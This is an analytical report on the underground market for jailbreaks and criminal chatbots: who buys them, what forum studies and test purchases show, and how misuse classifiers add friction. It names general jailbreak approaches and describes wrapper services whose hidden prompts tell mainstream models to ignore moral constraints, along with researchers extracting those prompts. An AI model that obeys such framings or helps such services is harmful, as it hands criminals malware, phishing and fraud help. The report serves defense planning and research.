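# Who buys jailbreaks and jailbroken AI models, and what this means for defense priorities

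## What is sold, who might buy it, and what a classifier can see

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware or instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a method of writing inputs, that gets a model to help anyway. Since 2023, people have sold jailbreaks, and chatbots they advertise as unrestricted, on criminal forums, Telegram and ordinary websites. AI companies have a practical interest in who the buyers are, because they cannot guard equally well against every kind of misuse and buyers are among the few would-be misusers whom outsiders can observe.

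### Refusals, jailbreaks and the four products

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, including harmful material. The developer then trains it on examples of good and bad answers until it is likely to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes what the model tends to do without deleting what it learned before. A jailbreak draws out that earlier learning by putting the request in a form to which the refusal training does not carry over. *Back to the Hype*, a 2024 survey of the criminal market by the security company TrendAI, lists role-play, hypothetical questions and switching languages among the common approaches. Developers respond with new training and new filters, so any one jailbreak tends to stop working over time.

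The simplest product is the jailbreak prompt, text that the buyer pastes into a mainstream chatbot. It can cost very little. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of the 2023 market, found two such prompts on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum, priced at ten units of the forum's own currency each.

A wrapper is a service that passes customers' messages to another company's model, usually with a hidden jailbreak prompt added so that customers don't have to paste one in themselves. Customers pay mostly for upkeep and anonymity; according to TrendAI, sellers promise an anonymous connection and a new prompt when the old one fails. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines Kriminal, a 2026 wrapper that costs from $12.99 to $99 a month. Kriminal's operators deny that it is a jailbreak around someone else's model, but their website's code names Grok, the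 model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the main engine.

Uncensored models need no jailbreak. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy or train it further until it rarely refuses. Others release models that never had much refusal training. Either way, the original developer cannot read the conversations, block the user or patch the copy on someone else's machine. Lin and colleagues traced one 2023 service to a freely downloadable variant of Meta's Llama 2.

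The fourth product, access resale, is discounted access to a mainstream model through stolen, shared or fraudulently opened accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes thieves who copy login tokens from infected computers and others who register fake accounts in bulk to collect free trial credits. Discounts reach 70 to 90 percent. The model still refuses the same requests, so a buyer who wants forbidden help also needs a jailbreak.

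Customers of a criminal chatbot service, meaning any paid chatbot advertised for crime, often cannot tell whether they are getting a wrapper or an uncensored model, because the two may have similar names and prices.

### From WormGPT to the 2026 market

The best-known of those names is WormGPT. According to Simonovich's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025), a Hack Forums member announced it in March 2023 and released it that June. It ran on GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters that was already two years old. A subscription cost roughly €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation about €5,000. On 8 August, the journalist Brian Krebs identified the creator as a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer (Krebs on Security, 2023). The programmer said he had roughly 200 paying customers and conceded that, apart from its large data set, WormGPT was no different from other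 uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT. WormGPT closed the same day, and its makers blamed the publicity.

Other sellers began using the name WormGPT. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, tested two Telegram bots launched under that name in October 2024 and February 2025. One ran on Mixtral, a downloadable model from the French company Mistral, and the other on Grok. Since August 2023, "WormGPT" has therefore been a name that anyone can use, and figures for one product with that name can't be applied to another.

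Sellers of branded criminal AI had mostly given up on building their own models. TrendAI's explanation is that training a competitive model takes a great deal of money and expertise, while a jailbreak lets sellers use one that a legitimate company has already paid to develop. Ciancaglini and Sancho found much the same at the end of 2025 in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*. The weekly stream of new names had stopped, a handful of wrappers had lasted, and they knew of no home-grown model running on criminals' own infrastructure.

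In August 2026, a seller on the Russian-language forum Exploit began advertising Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, at $35 to $75 a month. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the security company Sophos believes, with low confidence, that it runs on Qwen, a downloadable model family from Alibaba. If so, no patch by OpenAI or Anthropic would affect it. But Ciancaglini and Sancho judge downloadable uncensored models to be weaker than a jailbroken commercial one, and the Russian security company Positive Technologies estimates that open models trail closed ones by 5 to 13 months on hacking tasks.

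Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market splitting into cheap mass-market chatbots and specialised tools that can cost thousands of dollars. Rapid7 also warns that many small brands are short-lived rebrandings or scams.

### Six groups of possible buyers

The people who might want jailbreaks or jailbroken models differ in their goals, in what they could do without help and in how much they can spend, so "cybercriminals" is too coarse a word for them.

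| Group | Aim | Skill | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users | To see what a model does without its limits | Any, mostly low | Little; free tools will do |
| Seekers of sexual content | Erotic text or images, from the legal to fake nudes of real people and child abuse material | Low | Little to moderate |
| Low-skill criminals | Quick income from phishing, scams or ready-made malware | Low; they run what others wrote | Tens of dollars a month |
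| Professional criminals | Steady income from fraud, intrusion or extortion, or from selling tools to others | High in their own trade | Thousands of dollars, if the tool earns it back |
| State-backed groups | Espionage, sabotage or revenue for a government | High, in organised teams | Large budgets and their own hardware |
| People seeking mass casualties | To kill many people, for instance with a biological or chemical weapon | From none to expert | From almost nothing to an organisation's funds |

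The adverts seem written for low-skill criminals. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, Chester Wisniewski of Sophos says many of them are teenagers, or people in poor countries trying to support a family, and that scammers like to scam them. Sources disagree about whether the products help them much. Security companies, which sell defenses, commonly say that AI lowers the skill a criminal needs. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), an academic study of underground forums, found little sign of this. It reports that AI mostly helped people who could already program, and that novices did better with ready-made scripts.

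Professionals can be both sellers and buyers. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking actor called Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. State-backed groups have also used Claude, in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed and linked to China, but Ciancaglini and Sancho caution against inferring ordinary criminals' needs from such a case. A spy agency picks its targets and can work on them for months, while most criminals go after whatever is easy.

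Some adverts in this market invoke mass casualties. The maker of Xanthorox, another criminal chatbot service, posted a recording of the chatbot answering a question about how to build a nuclear bomb in a basement. Scientific American treats this as a stunt, since textbooks contain the same information and the obstacle is getting the nuclear material. The recording is evidence of what the seller thinks will impress customers, but very weak evidence of who those customers are.

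Many people who buy resold access belong to none of the six groups. They want an ordinary model for less money, or they live in China, where the leading American models are not available. Some may not realise that the purchase breaks the developer's terms.

### From advert to harm

The reported number of "users" of a service may refer to people who saw an advert for it, registered, paid, use it regularly or caused harm with it. These numbers differ widely.

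The Telegram channel for one of the later WormGPTs had about 7,500 members when Simonovich looked. Joining a channel takes one tap, so this figure measures the audience, not the number of buyers. Xanthorox had more than 600 followers when its maker had sold at least 13 subscriptions. The best single comparison comes from a leak described in *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication Открытые системы. Positive Technologies studied a criminal chatbot service with more than 4,000 registered users, of whom about 200 (about 5 percent) had bought access.

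People who pay for these services may never get access, or may hardly use them. Lin and colleagues paid the websites of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT and never received access to any of them. Kriminal's seller claims more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user, while its cheapest paid plan includes about 200 a month. These counts are weak evidence because they come from the seller and the service has a free tier, but they look more like people trying the service out than criminals using it for work. Revenue provides a rough cross-check. Lin and colleagues put WormGPT's income at over $28,000 in two months. Divided among the 200 customers its creator claimed, that is about $140 each, or a month or two of subscription, so very few can have bought the €5,000 version.

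None of this measures harm. A subscriber may send phishing emails every day that nobody answers, while someone who asks a single question may get the one thing missing from a serious attack. The mix of users also changes when they have to pay. Curious users probably make up much of the audience and drop out when asked for money. Professionals could be a handful of the paying customers and still cause most of the damage. The number of customers therefore doesn't show whether they include the few people who could do serious harm.

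### What a misuse classifier can see

In addition to refusal training, many developers use a misuse classifier, a separate model that reads the user's prompt, the main model's answer or the main model's internal activity, and blocks or flags the exchange if it looks harmful. The classifier typically produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking or flagging. Its input is usually limited to one exchange or conversation. Some developers also review whole accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single message shows, such as a long series of innocent-looking questions that together form an attack.

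What a developer can see depends on the product. When someone pastes a jailbreak prompt into their own account, the developer can see the text and which customer sent it. A wrapper sends all its customers' messages through a few accounts. The developer can read these exchanges and may recognise the hidden prompt attached to each one, but it doesn't know who the customers are. Closing an account cuts off every customer using it at once. ThreatDown points out that Kriminal spreads its business over a dozen suppliers, each of which can act only on its own share. With resold access, the name on the account belongs to a theft victim or to no real person. When someone runs an uncensored model on private hardware, none of the text reaches the developer's classifier.

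Classifiers also add computing to every exchange they check, and they make mistakes. Suppose that 100 out of a million exchanges include a request for help with a particular harm, and that a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking one in a thousand of the rest. It will block about 1,000 legitimate requests, so more than 90% of its blocks will be mistakes. A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more legitimate requests. The problem is worst where harmful and legitimate requests look alike. A security tester and a criminal hacker may ask for the same code, and a phishing email can look like an ordinary business email. The problem is smaller for requests about making a pathogen spread more easily, because few people have an innocent reason to ask, although some biologists do.

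Each additional harm that a developer covers brings more wrongful refusals, so the developer has to choose which harms to cover. It also cannot expect to stop everyone who attempts misuse. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in January that "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses". A classifier can reliably add friction, the extra time, money and risk that make misuse harder but not impossible. Friction may be enough to turn away a teenager with a $35 subscription, but a state-backed group can absorb a lot of it.

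Where friction does the most good depends on how many people in a group try, how much damage each could do, how much the model adds to what they could do with the best tools available without it (uplift), and what share of blocked attackers would get equivalent help elsewhere (displacement). Customer numbers are direct evidence only of how many people try, and only among those who need to buy. An expert can write a jailbreak or download a model for free, so payment may well select for people who can't, but it may equally select for professionals who would rather pay than spend an afternoon on it. The market can guide defense only once the evidence shows whether the people who buy overlap with the people who could do the most damage.

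## What buyers and sellers say on criminal forums

Criminal forums are the easiest place to watch people shop for jailbreaks and criminal chatbots, because many of them do it in public. In the largest study of these discussions, Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found a lot of curiosity but very few people describing success. Security companies that watch similar places report explosive growth, but they mostly count mentions of AI, which can come from buyers, sellers, sceptics or spam bots. Their reports therefore conflict with the study's findings less than they seem to.

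### How the Cambridge researchers chose what to read

Hughes and colleagues first searched for 13 terms, such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept a whole thread if any post in it matched. After dropping everything from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they had 97,895 threads running to December 2025. The search was very broad and would also match a seller's promise of "prompt delivery". The terms are English, so a Russian thread would probably match only if it contained a product name. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a press summary of the study, mentions a dataset of 100 million posts, but that is the size of the whole collection.

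The researchers then ran a topic model, software that turns each thread into numbers representing its meaning and groups threads with similar numbers. Of the 122 groups it produced, 11 were about AI, and threads on these subjects never passed 100 a month. The researchers checked the model on six boards devoted entirely to AI and found it had left 43.7% of the threads there ungrouped. The monthly counts are therefore too low, perhaps by nearly half, but they can still show which subjects rose and fell.

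Most of the findings come from two researchers who read about 3,200 threads, noted what each was about and gradually merged their notes into themes. They picked 300 threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across the model's topics. They selected the other 2,603 by using a small AI model on their own machines to search for threads about "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain words and letting an AI write it) and its hacking equivalent. One of the two also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

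The threads the AI chose were longer and more detailed than the random ones, and about 80% were relevant, but they included little beyond what its instructions described. The random threads contained uses of AI that were far more common on the forums and were missing entirely from the AI's selection. Anyone who read only that selection would have concluded that the forums were full of hackers programming with AI. The AI's finer labels were less reliable. It marked 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone past a barrier, which is the kind of evidence policymakers would look for, but the researchers found that such labels were almost always wrong.

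This weakens the study's later extension, which runs to July 2026 and brings the total to 175,290 threads. The researchers read 575 of them, and 548 of those came from AI labelling. Their findings about 2026 therefore deserve less confidence than those about earlier years. But the number of matching threads rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000, which suggests that talk about AI increased, unless the collection itself changed.

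### Many requests for free access, few accounts of success

Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussions of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT contained many requests for free access and long speculation about the future of hacking, but hardly anything about results. People who had tried the products often said they were not very useful, or complained that the code didn't work unless the user already knew how to fix it. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used one to learn hacking or build a working tool. WormGPT was better known in the press than on the forums, where fewer than 25 threads discussed it at any time.

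Asking for something free is weak evidence that someone would pay for it. Hughes and colleagues think much of this talk is social. People post what a chatbot wrote about a forbidden subject to take part in hacker culture, much as some people install an operating system made for hackers and never hack anything. If they are right, many of the people interested in these products are curious users, whatever they call themselves.

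Interest in criminal chatbots fell from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. Jailbreaking was easy at first, but after late 2024 users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within a week or even a few days. Some switched to jailbreaks for models they had downloaded. Those jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model, but the models were slower and much less useful.

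Hughes and colleagues take the complaints as evidence that safeguards add friction, but this doesn't settle whether the friction changes the economics of crime. The complaints may also suffer from selection bias, because someone with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet, since publicity helps the developer block it. The threads are therefore good evidence that public jailbreaks became scarce, but
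 little can be inferred from them about private ones.

Experienced programmers, who knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes in the answers, benefited most from AI. They used ordinary chatbots instead of web searches and code-sharing sites, often for a day job or a hobby, and didn't need a jailbreak for this. Forum users sometimes mocked people who tried to make criminal tools this way. When one user posted a recipe for hiding malware from antivirus software with help from the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst would need to work only an hour a day.

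AI made the most difference in schemes that were already automated and barely profitable. Forum users used it to fill websites with text that earned advertising money, run fake social media accounts, produce e-books and run romance scams on more victims at once. A typical scheme might bring in a few hundred dollars a week and still require a lot of manual work.

Sexual images were also for sale. In 2023 one seller offered AI-made nudes of any woman at $1 a picture, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to gauge how well safeguards work. The seller uses the model and the customer only buys the picture, so any count of people looking for jailbreaks would miss these customers.

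The largest change in 2026 was that criminals adopted Claude in large numbers for ordinary programming, at about the same time as legitimate developers did. They used it mostly for the parts of an illegal business that resemble any other business, where a misuse classifier would have little to block. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Others announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Fake offers of Claude access multiplied, and the sellers scammed some would-be buyers.

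### The forums that vet their members

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covers forums such as Exploit, XSS and RAMP, which admit people by invitation or after vetting. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette used the database of Flare Systems, a security company, whose AI search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 on malicious uses of AI. After checking summaries for relevance, they kept 163 threads from 21 forums. They left out threads about pornography and fake nudes, so their results don't cover people seeking sexual content.

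The two studies agree on most points. Dupont and colleagues found 61 threads about legal AI products, 32 of which mentioned ChatGPT, and 50 about criminal ones. Those 50 threads named 27 criminal products, but only six came up more than twice. WormGPT led with 13 mentions, some of them warnings that it was a scam. Experienced members dismissed many of these products as marketing for a jailbroken mainstream model. AI seemed more promising for scams than for writing malware. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025.

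They describe the participants differently, though. They rated 31.9% of the threads as showing expert knowledge of AI and 39.9% as showing little beyond ordinary chatbot use. The ratings apply to whole threads, so one expert among ten beginners could raise the score, but there clearly were some experts, and a few people with money to spend. One member of Dread, an English-language dark-web forum, offered $120 an hour for help setting up a private AI that would answer illegal questions. On Exploit, someone offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak, and another member replied that Claude's developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one. If so, anyone who finds a good jailbreak has a legal buyer with more money than most criminals.

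Dupont and colleagues also found that forum members had reasons other than quality not to buy. Members warned each other that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and that a criminal chatbot could be a police trap or could steal whatever its customers type. This fear probably deters professionals most, because they have more to lose than a teenager trying out a tool.

The study shares a weakness with the AI-selected part of the Cambridge sample, because an AI tool picked the candidate threads and may have favoured those that resembled the question. Dupont and colleagues add that some posters are undercover analysts from security companies or governments, who have to post regularly to keep their cover. Some of the apparent demand may therefore come from these analysts.

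### What the security companies count

The steepest growth figure comes from Halcyon, a company that specialises in ransomware, which examined 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). Posts mentioning AI crime tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, an increase of more than 3,800%. But December's 38 posts amount to about one for every three places watched, and from such a low base a few sellers can produce a huge percentage increase. One bot posting the same advert in all 77 channels every other day would add over 1,000 posts a month. Halcyon describes Telegram bots that distribute these products automatically, and the published figures don't separate repeated adverts from new ones.

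Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives the largest count. Flashpoint, which sells monitoring of criminal channels, found more than 22 million posts that discussed or advertised criminal uses of AI in the first half of 2026, or about 120,000 a day. Flare collects about 150,000 posts a day on every subject from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces, so forum conversation can't explain Flashpoint's count. Flashpoint says that offers of criminal AI are concentrated on messaging platforms such as Telegram, where it also saw "high-density spamming".

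Other counts are much smaller. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) draws on more than 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched nine hacking and fraud communities on Dread. They also report how much discussion there was of other topics, which the companies generally don't.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
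| Dupont and colleagues | Threads that the researchers judged relevant | January to July 2025 | 163 |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Posts and comments containing an AI term | February 2018 to January 2026 | 1,102 |
| Halcyon, in Muncaster | Posts mentioning AI crime tools | One month, February | 1,486 |
| BI.ZONE | Posts mentioning AI models and tools | Not stated | Over 7,400 |
| Hughes and colleagues | Threads with at least one keyword | November 2022 to July 2026 | 175,290 |
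| Flashpoint | Posts discussing or advertising AI for crime | January to June 2026 | Over 22 million |

We can't estimate the number of buyers from these figures. They differ by a factor of more than 100,000 because the sources searched different places, counted different units and defined "AI" differently.

Sundriyal and colleagues provide the most useful figures for judging how much of the discussion concerns AI. AI terms appeared in 0.30% of the 373,024 posts and comments they collected. The names of five criminal chatbots, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, appeared 109 times, or about three times per 10,000 posts and comments. They excluded the channels that marketplaces use for customer support, so they would have missed many adverts, but their data should include buyers discussing what they had bought.

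More adverts don't necessarily mean more customers. If AI makes it easy to put a product together, the number of sellers can rise while the number of buyers stays the same. That would fit the complaints Hughes and colleagues saw from people who couldn't sell what they had made. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes several new tools from adverts posted in spring 2026, including one for card fraud and malware, but its researchers did not validate the sellers' claims. Sophos also found sceptics and people worried about losing work to AI, and a keyword count would include their posts too.

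### Talk about the newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and claims to have jailbroken it appeared the next day. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes a Russian-speaking member of the forum ReHub who claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions on security topics. The member posted a demonstration and the complete jailbreak for others to use. Someone on Exploit asked whether anybody had tested the jailbreak. On 8 June, a Telegram user had claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Fable 5 or for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with it.

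The evidence is a handful of posts, with no confirmed sale or independent test. The posts show how quickly people try, and the one with the most detailed claim included a free file. When jailbreaks circulate for free, counting buyers will underestimate the number of users.

Other forum users had grown tired of jailbreaking. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) quotes forum users telling people who wanted Claude jailbreaks that the easy public ones were gone, and that new ones were expensive to develop because the accounts eventually got closed. Some sellers had moved on to packaged jailbreaks for coding agents, which are models that write and run programs on the user's computer. Forum users estimated that running a private model instead would cost $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of attack tools called local models "more of a burden than something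 productive".

ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, which covers the period after Fable 5 came out, describes a growing preference for uncensored models. Users accepted that these models were weaker because they were predictable and using them never got anyone's account closed. This differs from Check Point's findings, perhaps because downloadable models had improved by then or because the two companies read different forums. Both companies found that restrictions on the best models led people to give up some capability or a lot of time. ReliaQuest concludes that even imperfect guardrails are worth having.

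ReliaQuest also found better evidence of serious buyers than any of the mention counts provide. OpenAI and Anthropic offer vetted security professionals accounts with fewer restrictions. One forum user argued that such an account was the only stable option, even though Fable 5 was smarter, because a model is useless for crime if you can't get past its restrictions. Several others asked how to get an account, and one claimed to have paid $500. A seller who started at $140 raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand.

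ReliaQuest couldn't fully verify any of this, and a seller who claims high demand is advertising. But $500 is at least ten times the $15 to $50 a month that sellers on the same forums charged for a copycat WormGPT. Someone who pays that much probably expects to earn it back. This buyer wanted a legitimate account more than a jailbreak.

### What silence can mean

Hughes and colleagues accept that people may find effective uses for AI without posting about them, but argue that a secondary market would still appear. In the past, when criminals made tools that were hard to use, others began selling help with setting them up, and eventually sold the tools as a service. If AI had transformed hacking, the forums should by now be full of guides, add-ons and support.

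They found no such market for running networks of hijacked computers, knocking websites offline or cashing out stolen money. They did find forum members actively exchanging methods for spam and fake accounts, where AI helps. Members also have an incentive to talk, because showing off a working method earns them respect.

This argument works well for low-skill criminals, who have to ask others for help. It is weaker where an ordinary AI product already does the job. Hughes and colleagues describe users asking for bots that browse websites like a human. Other users told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no market for such bots developed. The researchers also found that discussion of AI-written articles declined steadily after an early peak, and they suggest that the methods had matured and people no longer needed to discuss them. If so, people may discuss a technology less because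 it works.

Sundriyal and colleagues had the same problem with Dread, where the community that discusses attacks on banks mentioned AI three times in eight years and the one for money laundering mentioned it five times. They say they can't tell whether AI has little to offer at those stages of a fraud, AI hasn't reached them yet, or people there don't discuss their methods on a semi-public forum.

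A few cases from outside the forums show that skilled people use AI quietly. In January 2026 Check Point Research exposed VoidLink, a sophisticated set of attack tools for Linux computers. Its analysts first thought a team had built it over several months, but planning files the developer had left exposed indicated that one person, directing a commercial AI coding tool, had produced over 88,000 lines of code in under a week. The malware itself showed no sign of this. Check Point believes that capable actors like this leave far fewer traces on open forums. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) also describes several criminal operations that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in campaigns lasting weeks. These cases don't show how many such people there are, but they mean that silence on the forums can't be taken as proof that skilled criminals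 get nothing from AI.

Parts of the secondary market that Hughes and colleagues were looking for have also begun to appear. Dupont and colleagues found programmers on Exploit and Dread offering to build custom systems, including an automated caller that talks victims into handing over security codes. ReliaQuest saw one developer charging from $1,500 to over $8,000 for complete AI products, and several people answering a request for an AI call centre. According to Sophos, known recruiters have been advertising for prompt engineers since the start of 2026, and Hughes and colleagues also note demand for AI skills that year. Most of this serves fraud, as the findings of Hughes and colleagues would predict, but Trim's attack platform, built on jailbroken Claude models, is for hacking.

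Flashpoint also suggests that public discussion has disappeared because criminals now run AI on private systems and no longer need to ask for help in public. This may be true, but counting posts can't test it. Flashpoint treats both 22 million posts and the disappearance of public discussion as signs of a mature criminal market, so either a rise or a fall in posts would fit that view.

A more concrete gap is that most academic work leaves out Telegram. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that communities may have moved there or to Discord, but argue that forums are still large markets and that any really useful method would spread to them. That may be true of methods, but it is less convincing for purchases, because Flashpoint's and Halcyon's evidence suggests that much of the selling happens on Telegram, where a customer can pay a bot without posting anything a researcher could read.

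The groups that could do the most damage have the least reason to appear on criminal forums. A state-backed group has its own experts, and someone planning mass murder is unlikely to seek help from card fraudsters. Their absence from forum studies therefore doesn't indicate whether they use jailbreaks.

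## What researchers got when they bought or took apart the services

Researchers who bought criminal chatbots or examined their code mostly found mainstream models behind a hidden prompt. Quality varied widely, and some sellers took the money and delivered nothing. Researchers need to test the products this way to learn what they are, because forum posts show only what people say about them.

### The 2023 market

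The largest set of test purchases dates from 2023, so the products are very old by AI standards. Lin and colleagues gathered 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums by searching for 145 keywords. They used GPT-4 to sort the listings and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised an AI service for crime, covering 14 services from 11 sellers.

The study's total of 212 is much higher because it includes 198 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on an existing model. Nobody had to buy these chatbots on a criminal market. To find them, the researchers picked out chatbots with suspicious descriptions, asked each for malware, phishing emails and fake websites, and counted those that gave at least one usable answer in three tries. The ones on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for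 a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots.

Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 paid services. Two were jailbreak prompts for the buyer to paste. For four others, the source code, network traffic or hosting page revealed the underlying model. For the last three, the researchers found only hints, so they sent the same malicious requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 answers and trained a program to identify which model wrote a text. Its precision and recall were both 0.87 on answers from known models. The program could choose only among those six, so it would have misidentified any service that used a different model, but its choices matched the hints.

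Six of the seven services that came with a model sent their customers' requests to OpenAI. Three used the Davinci models, which had so little refusal training that Lin and colleagues class them as uncensored. When OpenAI retired those models on 4 January 2024, all three services stopped working. Of the 198 public chatbots, 196 ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Most subscriptions cost roughly $65 to $120 a month, though one service charged 78 cents for 50 messages and another charged $199 a month. Paying more did not buy better results. BadGPT cost $120 a month, but only 22% of its answers to requests for malware contained code that would compile, meaning a computer would accept it as a valid program. Evil-GPT charged a one-time fee of $10, and its rate was 57%. EscapeGPT had the highest rate, 67%.

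Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of business software. Of the 50 attempts they received, 22 compiled, but none exploited either flaw. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw.

The phishing that customers were paying for in 2023 was not very good either, and was easier to spot than what criminals already had. When the researchers showed 83 people a mixture of real and fraudulent emails, the participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by the services and 69% of those from before ChatGPT. For fake websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. For both the services' phishing and the older phishing, the test hid senders' addresses and web addresses, which often give a scam away. Models have improved a lot since, so these results can't be applied to services that run on current ones.

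The study's estimate of WormGPT's income is probably too high. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and counted 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, totaling 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether. They convert these amounts to $26,783 and $1,542. But a bitcoin cost roughly $25,000 to $30,000 that summer and an ether roughly $1,550 to $1,900, so the payments were worth about $10,000 to $12,000 in total. The two published amounts are close to the prices of one bitcoin and one ether in October 2023, so the researchers may have mistakenly added up those prices instead of the value of the payments.

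The lower total makes the average payment about $130, or roughly one month's subscription. Divided among the 200 customers that WormGPT's creator claimed, that total is only $50 to $60 each instead of $140. Either the creator exaggerated or many customers paid in some other way. The last payment came five weeks after WormGPT announced its closure, so some buyers may have got nothing for their money.

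### Getting a chatbot to name its model

Later researchers often began by asking the chatbot what it was. When Simonovich gained access to the two later WormGPTs on Telegram, he used jailbreaks to make them reveal their hidden prompts. The first one's output named Grok as its underlying model, and its prompt contained instructions to get around Grok's safeguards. A few days later he extracted a new version of the prompt, in which the seller had added instructions not to reveal it.

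The second bot's hidden prompt told it not to answer as the standard Mixtral model. When pressed, the bot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, such as how many of its specialised sub-networks process each piece of text. Simonovich is highly confident that the bot runs on Mixtral. The technical details are weaker evidence than the prompt, because Mixtral's design is public and another model could have repeated published details. But a seller would have little reason to mention Mixtral in the prompt of a bot that ran on something else.

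Xanthorox's maker claimed to have built custom models and to run them on dedicated servers, which was harder to believe from the start. For *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo asked the chatbot for its hidden prompt and got it without resistance. The prompt told the model to ignore moral constraints and to play a flirtatious woman. An unrestricted model wouldn't need a jailbreak. When asked, the chatbot repeatedly said that it was based on Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's own computers. The researchers also inferred the exact version from the chatbot's statement about how much text it could handle at once, but that inference is shaky because chatbots are often wrong about their own specifications.

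Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models. In February 2026, Google added that the service ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini. This is the most certain identification of any service here, because Google can check its own records instead of relying on what a chatbot says about itself.

ThreatDown examined the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. It contains a list of suppliers, each with a link to the page where Kriminal's operators top up their credit. The suppliers include xAI, which makes Grok, and OpenRouter, which provides access to models from Mistral and Meta. When asked to drop its persona, the chatbot replied that it was Grok 4. The code lists versions of Grok 3, so the evidence is consistent about the company but not the version.

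SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) presents the link to Grok as its firmest finding because two separate methods led to it. The evidence that the service uses Claude is weaker. The code includes Claude as an option for long documents but doesn't show how the operators get access to it, and the chatbot did not confirm its use.

Luciferus is the least certain case. Its seller claims a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. In Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?*, which Markovic summarises, the researchers could not verify this and only tentatively linked Luciferus to Qwen. They used the cheapest plan to request a simple program for controlling someone else's computer remotely, and received source code with an explanation in Russian. They did not run the code, so the test shows that Luciferus doesn't refuse such requests but not that its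 malware works.

The models behind some services remain unidentified. In late 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined WormGPT 4, another service reusing the WormGPT name. The service produced a working script for encrypting a victim's files and a ransom note, but its developers would neither confirm nor deny that they were jailbreaking someone else's model. *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes a service whose claims the security company Trellix could not verify.

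| Service | Advertised price | Underlying model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT bot of October 2024 | Not reported | Mixtral | High, from the hidden prompt |
| WormGPT bot of February 2025 | Not reported | Grok | Fairly high, from the bot's answers and hidden prompt |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for the advanced package | Gemini and other products | Very high for Gemini, which Google confirmed |
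| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | Unknown | None |
| Kriminal | Free tier, then $12.99 to $99 a month | Grok, plus Mistral, Llama and perhaps Claude | Very high for Grok, moderate for Claude |
| Luciferus | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website | Perhaps Qwen | Low |
| MessiahGPT | 50 free questions, then from $8 a month | Unknown | None |

The cheapest subscriptions now cost much less than most did in 2023, although seven services are too few to establish a trend. Lifetime access to WormGPT 4 costs less than five monthly payments, which suggests that the seller doesn't expect customers to stay, or doesn't expect to stay in business.

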